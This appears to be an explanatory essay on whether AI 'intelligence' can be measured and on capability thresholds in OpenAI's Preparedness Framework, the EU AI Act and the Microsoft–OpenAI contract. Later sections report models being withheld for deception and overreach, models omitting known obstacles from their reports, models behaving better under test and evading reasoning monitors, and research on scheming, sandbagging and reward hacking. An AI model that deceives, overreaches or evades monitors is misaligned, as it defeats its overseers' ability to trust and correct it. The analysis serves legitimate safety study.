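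A general factor also does not support conclusions about a kind of task that the tests leave out. Epoch's main index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch added 34 of them to build a separate cyber index. A hospital that wants to know whether a model could break into its network should look at the cyber index before the main one, and preferably at a test on systems like its own.

Brockman's phrase "generally smarter than humans" needs yet another kind of evidence. Epoch's index places models relative to one another and has no fixed point for people. Adding one would be difficult because people find some tasks easy that models find hard, so no single ranking of tasks by difficulty fits both. A general factor that accounts for most of the differences among language models may be of little use for describing how any of them differs from a person.

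## Whether intelligence is a real property or a label

A general factor cannot show whether "intelligence" names something inside a system that makes it do well or is only a label for doing well. The difference matters for prediction, as it does in medicine. If influenza is causing a patient's fever, cough and aching joints, a doctor can predict what will happen next and treat the cause. If the symptoms have separate causes that happened to coincide, "ill" still describes the patient, but the doctor can predict much less from it and no single drug will treat all the causes.

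### Realism, pluralism and the summary view

Oldenburg and colleagues describe realism and pluralism as two ends of a spectrum. They define realism as three claims: that a single universal process makes every intelligent system intelligent, that researchers can discover this process, and that they can rank systems by how closely each approximates it. Under this view, a brain and a neural network may still differ greatly in detail, just as two computers can run the same sorting method at different speeds.

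Pluralists deny all three claims. They believe that intelligence consists of many processes with no common measure, and that each can be understood only in the setting where it developed. The desert ant, for example, finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of how far and in which direction it has walked. This method would fail in a forest full of obstacles, where an animal that relied on landmarks would do better. A realist would answer that both animals are solving the same problem, finding a good route with limited information. A pluralist would reply that these are the same problem only as a human observer describes them.

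The psychologists Han van der Maas, Kees-Jan Kan and Denny Borsboom defended a third view in 2014, when they revived Boring's remark that intelligence is what the tests test. They argued that if abilities strengthen one another, as in van der Maas's mutualism model, the general factor is only an index, a weighted sum that causes nothing. Similarly, a consumer price index combines rents, bus fares and the price of bread, and it can be well or badly constructed, but it doesn't cause those prices to rise. Van der Maas and his colleagues concluded that the choice between indexes is practical and depends mainly on how well each one predicts.

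On this summary view, "Astra is more intelligent than Sol" means that Astra scores higher on some chosen index. The statement may be true and useful, but it doesn't explain why Astra scores higher. A strict pluralist would refuse to make the comparison. A researcher might also combine these views, for example by believing in one universal process but testing each field separately because nobody has a universal test.

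### Opposite readings of the same results

Language models improve smoothly across many tasks as developers give them more data and computing power. Realists take this as a sign that the models are approaching one general process. Pluralists attribute it to larger collections of text, which contain more patterns of more kinds, and to developers' success in optimising for their own benchmarks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Oldenburg and colleagues cite as an example of a pluralist, borrows a comparison from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who said that calling such advances a first step towards general intelligence was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

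The two camps also disagree about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. Some realists see a real leap in reasoning, while pluralists suspect that the scoring makes steady progress look like a breakthrough. Suppose a test gives credit only if all five digits of an answer are right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 90%, its pass rate will rise from 3% to 59%.

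Realists tend to think a model fails because it lacks parts that engineers can add, while pluralists tend to see its failures as signs of a basic mismatch between statistical learning and living minds. The history of planning tests favours the realists' forecast, since later models solved many problems of the kind that earlier ones had failed. But the same progress would also occur in Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where developers fix many separate weaknesses.

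According to Oldenburg and colleagues, these beliefs also lead the camps to fear different things. Realists worry about a system that overtakes people in general intelligence and pursues its own goals in every field, so they look for safety methods that work everywhere. Pluralists prioritize harms in particular settings, such as biased software in criminal courts, lost jobs and misinformation, and want separate safeguards for each.

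People's views on whether intelligence is a real property need not determine which dangers they fear. Chalmers's version of the intelligence explosion requires only a capacity to build better AI systems, which a pluralist can accept as one capacity among many. A realist who expects slow progress may worry more about the courts than about an explosion. An assessor can therefore examine the evidence for each danger without first deciding what intelligence is.

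### The argument that models already have general intelligence

In February 2026, seven months before Astra's release, four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in the journal Nature that general intelligence had already arrived. The argument of Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, has five steps:

1. People have general intelligence. Some philosophers deny that anyone does, but this view is too remote from most discussion of AI to consider here.
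2. General intelligence means competence that is both broad and deep. It does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human way of thinking or superhuman ability.
3. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. No single test settles the matter, but evidence accumulates.
4. We should judge machines in the same way.
5. Leading models have already supplied more evidence than we normally ask of a person. So insofar as individual people have general intelligence, these models do too.

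University of California researchers graded the evidence of intelligence on three levels, according to an article by Erika Johnson for the university. The first is adequate conversation, the second is expert work such as winning olympiad medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the third is revolutionary discovery. They judged that models had reached the first two levels, and few people ever reach the third. Other researchers at the university had found that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans.

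Philosophers replied within hours in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on Daily Nous, a news site for their profession. Tim Maudlin described the step from behaviour to intelligence as an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting an unseen cause because it explains the facts better than its rivals do. Such an inference should use everything we know. A quick look is usually enough to identify fruit in a grocery shop, but not if we know that people have spent years making convincing imitations. Maudlin thinks we are in that position with language models, because engineers built them to produce humanlike text.

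He also argued that behaviour can't define intelligence, because a large enough table of stored replies could answer any typed question without being intelligent. Nobody could build this table, since even a list of every possible message of 60 letters and spaces would have about 10⁸⁶ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin accepts this but says his point is about the concept of intelligence. He adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can give good answers without being so large, but this assumes the disputed claim that the models are unintelligent. The table refutes a definition of intelligence by output alone, but it is weaker evidence against inferring intelligence from a real model's behaviour, because a real model that answers new questions well must produce the answers by some more compact method.

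In *AI and the human mind*, published in Nature, Vannacci (2026) raises a different objection. He denies that people and models are comparable black boxes. He argues that we don't fully understand how the human mind produces behaviour, and that our concept of intelligence comes from observing people. But we built language models, and we know that they work by predicting the next token. He thinks this is enough to explain their behaviour, so he sees no need to invoke intelligence. Before calling a system AGI, he would want evidence that its known mechanism can't fully explain what it does.

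This requirement is too strict. People would not stop being intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained how neurons produce speech. Next-token prediction also explains less than Vannacci suggests. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 both produce text this way, so it cannot explain why GPT-5 is far better at planning. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature comment, told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities arose. But Vannacci is right that knowing how a system was made should affect how we interpret its scores, for example when its training data may have included the exam questions.

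Gary Marcus and two colleagues also replied in Nature, objecting that Chen and colleagues had mistaken success on benchmarks for general intelligence. In a longer version of the reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had not seen before. The pigeons did not need flexible reasoning to do this. In a more recent experiment, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources and often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models remained confident.

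Chen and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by saying that no single test is decisive. But adding more tests helps only if they have different weaknesses. A hundred exams with clear questions would still reveal little about how a model behaves when the evidence is unclear. The news experiment suggests including doubtful cases and checking whether the model becomes less certain. This remedy does not require agreement about what happens inside the model.

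In their Nature comment, Chen and colleagues also answer several objections in advance, with mixed success. Some critics object that models invent facts, and they reply that people also have false memories and still count as intelligent. Others object that models learn slowly, and they reply that someone who takes ten years to master chess plays as well as someone who reached the same level in one. This is true of skill at chess, but it would not persuade Chollet, who wants to measure the speed of learning.

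On agency, they answer that an oracle could be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. Will Conner objects on Daily Nous that this hardly engages with the view that general intelligence includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations. On bodies, they point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence, and call the demand for a body anthropocentric. But they informally define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Daniel Story finds it puzzling to define AGI by human abilities and then call it a bias when critics mention one that models lack.

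The Nature comment's argument starts by assuming that people have general intelligence. This is the most important step for the dispute between realists and pluralists, because it avoids the question of whether general intelligence is one thing. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubts that Turing would have accepted the assumption. Turing had a precise idea of a universal computer, but Easwaran sees no sign that he thought of intelligence as universal in the same way. The argument's conclusion is also conditional, and it allows people to have different profiles of ability. The blog post *Turing cycles* accepts much of the argument but describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so its answer to the comment's question is both yes and no. The comment makes a good case for applying the same standard to people and machines, but it does not show that any single property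 explains their success.

A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on another philosophy blog, Leiter Reports, raised a separate difficulty. Before asking whether "it" is intelligent, we have to say whether "it" means GPT-5, one conversation with GPT-5 or the whole service. People have separate bodies, but the company that sells an AI product partly determines the product's boundaries. This is less of a problem for testers, who can specify the model, the harness and the length of the session.

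### Strange intelligence

A few months after ChatGPT's release, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski compared it to a space alien that had suddenly appeared and could talk like a person, according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make this strangeness central to a theory of intelligence. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that its results or workings resemble ours. A "strange" intelligence combines abilities far above ours with mistakes that almost no person would make.

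Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence by the ability to achieve goals in many environments, but they reject combining the results into one score. Even if someone listed every kind of mental task and weighted each one to give a system an intelligence of 3.56, equally sensible weights could produce a very different figure. They therefore also reject the idea that AI advances along a single scale from narrow AI through human-level AGI to superintelligence.

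Image recognition shows why one failure is poor evidence about the whole system. Small changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a program mistake one object for another. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the image that people can't see, which counts against critics' conclusion that such programs understand nothing. People also make predictable mistakes about optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that they lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that, by the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test does not show that a machine has the other abilities that usually accompany such a score in people.

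Safety assessors who wait for AI to become broadly humanlike before preparing for superhuman abilities may wait too long. A system that makes childish mistakes at other tasks could still be better than any human at breaking into networks, and its break-ins would be just as harmful.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a single number for intelligence loses a great deal of information when abilities correlate weakly. Their objection is therefore weaker for comparisons between two language models, whose test scores correlate fairly strongly, than for comparisons between a model and a person.

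The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that some abilities compete with one another. Exploring, which means trying unlikely possibilities, takes time away from exploiting what one already knows. Children are better suited to exploring and adults to exploiting. In a 2014 experiment by Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and colleagues, young children were better than adults at working out that a machine lit up only when certain blocks were placed on it together. The adults did worse because they stuck to the more usual assumption that each block works by itself. If abilities compete in this way, any ranking of intelligence depends on the task. A realist can accept this and say that the best strategy varies with the time and resources available. The trade-off may also be weaker for AI, since a company can run one copy of a model to explore and another to exploit.

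### Weights as value judgements

Anyone who combines abilities into one score has to decide how much weight to give each. Hendrycks and colleagues make mathematics a tenth of general intelligence, while DeepMind's list of ten faculties doesn't list it separately. No experiment could show which choice is right, because the two groups disagree about what should count. In a 2024 paper, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart traced choices like these through many definitions of AGI and argued that presenting the definitions as purely technical hides the social and political values behind them. Anyone whose definition counts programming but not caring for a frightened patient is treating programming as more important.

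Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) add that the emphasis on AGI makes it harder for researchers to give well-founded reasons for their goals. A laboratory that says it is working towards AGI may seem to have explained its purpose without saying who will benefit.

A combined score can still be meaningful despite this critique. A price index also depends on a judgement about whose spending matters, and pensioners and students may need different indexes. Once statisticians have chosen the weights, whether the index rose is a matter of fact. A combined score for AI can be just as factual, provided its designers publish and explain the weights so that a hospital with different priorities can recalculate it.

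### When every adaptation counts as intelligent

Pluralists have a difficulty too, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If intelligence is any mental strategy that works in its own setting, every surviving species has it, so the word can't distinguish a chess champion from a slime mould. Strict pluralism also makes it impossible to compare systems, because each is judged only in its own environment.

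Oldenburg and colleagues suggest using other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents, how efficient it is in its environment and how inventive it is compared with others. These are relations between particular systems, so they don't require a universal scale. This is an improvement for safety, because an assessor looking for systems that are "dangerous to hospital networks" knows what to test. But the assessor then needs standards that make sense to people as well as to the machine, which a strict pluralist has trouble supplying.

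A milder pluralism avoids much of the problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not rank all systems on a single scale, but they accept that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible measure. Some comparisons, such as Astra with Deep Blue, give the same result under every sensible set of weights, while others, such as Astra with Sol, depend on which weights are chosen. Someone who holds this view can use the word "intelligence" for the first kind of comparison and name the specific tasks for the second.

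### Replacing intelligence with generality

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that evaluations measure generality instead of intelligence. To show that intelligence tests are a poor guide to what users want, they first compare models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with their rankings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Models with higher scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles did not reliably rank higher with voters. The text gives no correlation figure, so the strength of the mismatch is unclear. The votes are also an imperfect standard, because a person may prefer a well-written wrong answer to a clumsy right one.

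Dhar and colleagues separate three assumptions that often go together. Generality is the aim of doing well on many tasks, stability is the belief that a fixed set of tasks can stand for all the rest, and realism is the belief that one inner capacity explains success. In their example, engineers can aim to build robots that do well at handball, badminton and polo without believing in a hidden "athletic intelligence". They conclude that evaluation needs to assume only generality.

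Their basic measure is expected performance:

E(M) = average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(t) is model M's success on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is a probability distribution that says how often each task occurs. Two models with the same average can still behave differently, so they also consider difficulty. Let ψ(h) be the model's average success on tasks of difficulty h, and h̄ the average difficulty of the tasks it succeeds at. Then:

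S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

generality = 1 / S

S is the spread of the model's successes over difficulty. The next table applies these formulas to three invented models. It uses equal numbers of tasks at four levels of difficulty and replaces the integral with a sum.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Expected performance | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.71 | 1.41 |
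| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.24 | 0.45 |

A and B have the same average, but a user can rely on A for easy tasks, while B fails half of them. The generality score reflects this difference. But C, which solves everything, gets the lowest score because success on harder tasks increases the spread. The formula therefore can't rank models by itself. Dhar and colleagues adapted it from a 2021 paper by Hernández-Orallo and others, which described generality as comprehensive success up to some level of difficulty. By that description, A and C would both be fully general, and C would be more capable.

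The proposal still requires a choice of weights. Expected performance has the same form as Legg and Hutter's sum, with Q in place of their preference for simple environments. Dhar and colleagues ask for a "diverse and representative" sample of tasks, but a sample can only be representative of a particular population of tasks. Suppose one model succeeds on 90% of invoices and 50% of contracts, and another on 70% of invoices and 90% of contracts. For a firm whose work is 80% invoices and 20% contracts, the first model has the higher overall success rate, 82% to 74%. For a law office with the opposite mix, the second does better, 86% to 58%.

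Either office can find its own Q by counting last month's documents, so the weights are a question of fact once the use is stated. Nobody can do the same for a claim like "generally smarter than humans", because there is no agreed record of all the tasks that matter. Dhar and colleagues show that testing on more independent tasks reduces the error in the estimated average, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tasks, so a hundred tasks would give about a tenth of the error of one. This helps only after someone has chosen the Q from which to draw the tasks.

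Testers also need a scale for difficulty. Dhar and colleagues tie difficulty to the resources required to solve a task, but a model that can solve olympiad problems may fail at tasks that take a person seconds. A jagged profile will look like a lack of generality if testers measure difficulty in human hours, but much of the jaggedness may disappear if they measure it by how often models fail. The new word is an improvement because it directs attention to what a model can do and how reliably, though someone still has to choose the tasks.

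### The AI effect

People have often stopped treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine could do it, a pattern researchers call the AI effect. The computer scientist John McCarthy reputedly said, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Chen and colleagues criticise sceptics who always predict that machines will fail just beyond what they have already achieved, and call this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

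Changing the standard for intelligence can be reasonable. Deep Blue's victory showed that a machine could play superb chess without the wider abilities that chess was supposed to reveal, so people had good reason to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence.

Asking what evidence prompted a change of test helps distinguish learning from evasion. A critic who rejects a test after a machine passes it should be able to name something the test was supposed to predict that the machine still can't do. The replacement test should also be fair to people, so it shouldn't demand revolutionary discoveries as proof of general intelligence, because nearly everyone would fail.

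In a discussion on Leiter Reports, one commenter described asking language models to draw a possum with five parts of its body labelled. The models drew the animal well but placed the labels almost at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot. He took this as a sign that they lack experience of the physical world. Another commenter thought it was probably an engineering problem and expected models to pass within one to three years. If they do, the first commenter could evade the result by saying that labelling animals never mattered. But if he showed that the same models still can't label the parts of an unfamiliar machine, that would be evidence that the possum test had missed what he was looking for.

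Enthusiasts can change the standard too. Quattrociocchi and colleagues complain that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, but some people now use it to mean high benchmark scores or the ability to do a large share of paid work. Stating a test in advance, as Marcus and Brundage did with their ten tasks, makes it harder for either side to change the standard unnoticed. OpenAI set a standard in its charter, but Brockman used a different one when he announced the AGI era.

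## Capability thresholds in safety frameworks, laws and contracts

Brockman announced AGI without naming a test, but in April 2025 OpenAI had published a standard for judging a narrower question, whether a model could do severe damage by attacking computer systems. Two days before Astra's launch, the company announced that the model had met this capability threshold. The threshold's wording doesn't mention intelligence. Laws and contracts also impose duties based on what AI can do, but some use broader terms, such as "general-purpose" and "AGI", that are harder to test.

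### From a harm to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. An ability must meet five conditions to get on the main list. It must have a plausible way to cause harm, the harm must be severe, and there must be tests that closely track the danger. The harm must also be new, meaning that people could not have caused it on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of 2021, and it must either happen immediately or be impossible to remedy.

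Three areas met these conditions, and OpenAI set two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help when connected to equipment |
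| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Does the work of a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

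At the High level, OpenAI requires strong safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, because a model might cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it.

The self-improvement row comes close to measuring the feedback that Chalmers's version of the intelligence explosion depends on. If a new generation of models took 20 weeks in 2024, a Critical model would cut that to four. OpenAI could check this from dates alone, but only after the acceleration had lasted for months. It therefore also watches for a superhuman research agent, which should appear earlier but is harder to recognise.

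Anthropic also has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help for people with basic technical training who want to make known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage. The two thresholds involve different abilities, despite being numbered like levels on one scale. A beginner needs patient instruction in routine techniques, while an expert team needs help with unsolved problems. A model could be good at one and poor at the other, so a company has to test for both.

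### How OpenAI judged Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes the tests that led to the designation on 1 September. Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen those flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and during the test it found and used two previously unreported flaws.

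Specialists then tested Astra on a browser and an operating system with strong defences. It found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as someone opened a file. In the operating system, it found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control.

These tests have better construct validity than most of the examinations and puzzles that developers cite, because the task is almost the same as the ability described in the threshold. An assessor who has seen a model break into a well-defended browser needs to infer little to conclude that it can break into other well-defended software. The assessor must still use some judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" systems without saying how many.

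A later result shows how broadly that word can be interpreted. OpenAI also rated Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the model exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems when the security firm Irregular tested it. But no model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. Both findings are compatible with a Critical rating, because a model that can break into many well-protected systems is dangerous even if others withstand it. When a rating serves as a warning, it is reasonable to err on the side of caution in such cases. The drawback is that legitimate security researchers get less help, and OpenAI admits that the GPT-6.2 models are less useful than the original Astra for permitted cybersecurity work.

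The designation required OpenAI to guard against malicious users and against the model taking unauthorised actions by itself. To counter malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more often. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and Sol refused 59%. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 of them against Astra would still have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore added programs that check requests and accounts, and reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers.

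To guard against unauthorised actions, it added programs that monitor Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that similar monitoring during research adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models.

The 2025 framework has a stricter rule for Critical models, requiring OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, but continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. Whether this followed the rule depends on when the duty began. If it began on the day of the designation, OpenAI already had new safety requirements in place. If it began on 7 August, when OpenAI first could not rule out a Critical level, the continued work is harder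 to reconcile with the word "halt". A staff committee recommends what to do in such cases and OpenAI's leaders decide, overseen by a board committee. OpenAI therefore wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and chose the date on which the result took effect.

### Knowledge tests and real help

OpenAI could test Astra's cyber skills by letting it attack real software in a closed environment. Assessors can't responsibly test a biological threshold by asking volunteers to make a weapon, so they rely on substitutes. The easiest substitute is a written test of laboratory knowledge, but it doesn't directly measure whether a model gives a beginner meaningful help, which is what the High threshold concerns.

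In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues directly measured how much AI models help novices with laboratory work. They gave 153 novices a series of harmless biology tasks and compared those who could use AI models with those who had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. On this measure the models made no detectable difference, although models of that period did well on written biology tests.

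So few people finished that the trial cannot rule out a useful effect from AI. The percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to about 6 points better, so AI could have come close to doubling the success rate without the trial showing it. Completing a whole sequence is also a demanding measure. Suppose a procedure has five steps and a novice has a 57% chance of managing each one, and so about a 6% chance of finishing. Help that raised the chance per step to 65% would double the chance of finishing, to about 12%, and a trial of this size would probably miss it.

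Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, so their result is weak evidence about how much help Astra would give. It is better evidence about testing methods. A company that used only written test scores to decide when to impose safeguards could impose them too early, as it might have done with those models, or too late, if a later model were much better at teaching but had only slightly more knowledge.

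### What a list of abilities leaves out

A list of thresholds protects only against the dangers on it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers. The five conditions do exclude some serious possibilities. A danger that nobody knows how to measure fails the second condition, however great it is, and a harm that builds up slowly and can be reversed fails the last, even if it affects millions of people.

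OpenAI partly allows for this with a second list of abilities that it studies but does not yet formally track. The list includes carrying out long tasks without direction, surviving and spreading without human help, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI can move an ability from this list to the main one.

Companies can also remove abilities from the list, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it moved persuasion out of the framework and said it would deal with it through rules for its models and users. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its regulatory duties, has risk levels for harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as for cyberattacks and weapons. The two documents give different impressions of whether OpenAI treats the ability to manipulate people as a severe risk.

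The main list has another gap concerning propensity. A critic noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that, of the three areas, only cybersecurity has a High threshold that explicitly requires safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. The gap did not matter for Astra, because its cyber skills triggered those safeguards. It could matter for a model that was mediocre at hacking but often deceived the people supervising it.

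After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published at launch, has one chapter on the dangerous abilities that the framework tracks and another on behaviour, such as whether the model respects warnings, deceives users or behaves differently when it suspects a test.

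### The model that OpenAI held back

In late September OpenAI dropped its plan to release an update called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company explained that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to exceed its instructions to finish a task (Jackson, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, 2026).

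Ability alone can't explain this decision, because OpenAI released one model that was worse at hacking than the one it held back and another that was better. It had already released the original Astra, which was at the Critical level, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Infobae, GPT-6.2 Astra managed to run code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts on an internal test with recent browser flaws, against 31.5% for the original. A ranking by general intelligence would have predicted the decision no better than a ranking by cyber skill.

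This was a sensible use of evidence about propensity, but the 2025 framework gives no rate of deception or overreach at which OpenAI must hold a model back. The missing limit mattered when OpenAI released GPT-6.2. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a discussion of the new safety report, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models were more likely than the original Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. The new models may have had the fault to a much smaller degree, but without a published limit outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI applied the same standard both times. Jackson approves of holding back GPT-6.1 but argues that a private company should not make that decision.

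OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now prepares safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and requires stronger evidence of good behaviour at each stage of training. Such evidence is harder to collect than evidence of ability, because a single successful break-in proves that a model is capable of one, while no number of tests can prove that it will never attempt one without permission.

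Astra, for example, never went beyond its authorised target in the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in. But a model that misbehaves once in a thousand tasks would have a 90% chance of completing a hundred tests without incident, and would misbehave about a thousand times over a million tasks.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than the original Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Good behaviour in testing from such a model is weaker evidence of how it will behave once deployed.

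*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines how far such tests can be trusted. It reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could make an AI system hard to control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the developer wanted). Three reviewers judged whether each study measured the right property, covered enough of it and applied outside the laboratory, and no study rated well on the last point. The paper calls the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence and does not mean that loss of control is unlikely.

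The models in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so some of the conclusions may already be out of date. For example, the evidence then leaned slightly against situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. But however good the models become, a tester would have to give a system a real opportunity to seize control to find out under fully realistic conditions whether it would. Uuk and colleagues conclude that responsible researchers may never obtain that kind of evidence for the most dangerous properties.

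### Whether a general score could warn of unlisted abilities

Assessors might be able to use an index such as Epoch AI's to decide when to look for abilities they have overlooked, although it can't show them what those abilities are. For example, a company could ask specialists to search freely for dangerous abilities whenever a new model scored 5 points higher than the last one they had searched. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, they would do this about every four months. They could expect to find something because language models' scores on most tests rise together, so a model that scores much higher than earlier ones has probably also improved at things nobody tested.

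The index would be a poor reason to skip safety tests. Sol and Claude Opus 5 had almost the same score on it in July, but very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games. A developer could also train a small model for one dangerous skill without raising its general score much, and a customer could add tools that make an existing model more dangerous without changing its score. There is also little reason to expect an average of test scores to show whether a model will exceed its instructions. A large rise in the index should therefore prompt wider testing, but the ordinary tests should be run even if the rise is small.

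### General terms in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses general descriptions of capability to decide which companies must look for dangers. It defines a general-purpose model partly as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". A smaller group has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers of models in this smaller group have extra duties, such as testing for serious risks and reducing them.

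"High-impact" compares a model with other models, while OpenAI's Critical threshold describes something a model can do. A model that matches the best of 2024 may fall far behind the best of 2026, but it is still just as dangerous to a hospital with old software. A relative standard focuses attention on the newest models, which are the most likely to have unknown abilities, but it provides little information about how dangerous any of them is.

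Because "most advanced" is hard to measure, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, though the developer can argue that it poses no such risk. The number of training operations is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold, although users might not notice the difference.

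A company can count operations before training starts, which is the great advantage of this measure. But the count only measures the computation used to train a model, and two models with the same count can differ greatly in skill. It also leaves out the harness, which made a large difference to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

A developer whose model crosses the threshold still needs to know what to test for. Uuk and colleagues explain that the code of practice accompanying the law lists four kinds of risk that developers must assess, including loss of control. European officials thus use the general term to identify the models that need attention, and the list to show their developers where to start.

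### AGI as a contract term

A vague word can cause more trouble in a contract, where money depends on whether the word applies. Microsoft's early investment in OpenAI gave it rights to OpenAI's technology, and some of these rights were to end when OpenAI achieved AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) traces how the two companies changed the arrangement.

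Under the terms in force from 2019, OpenAI reportedly made the initial decision about whether it had reached AGI, although it had a financial interest in the answer. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration, but their announcement did not define AGI. A panel can stop one side from deciding alone. Without an agreed definition, however, its members would first have to choose one, which researchers have not managed to agree on, and the losing side would have reason to dispute their choice.

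In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era five months later, much less money depended on whether he was right. Neither company has explained the change, and Aguilera Briones warns against guessing at their motives. Still, both companies had ample legal resources and a strong interest in a workable definition of AGI, and their new terms rely less on the word.

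### Public statements about superintelligence

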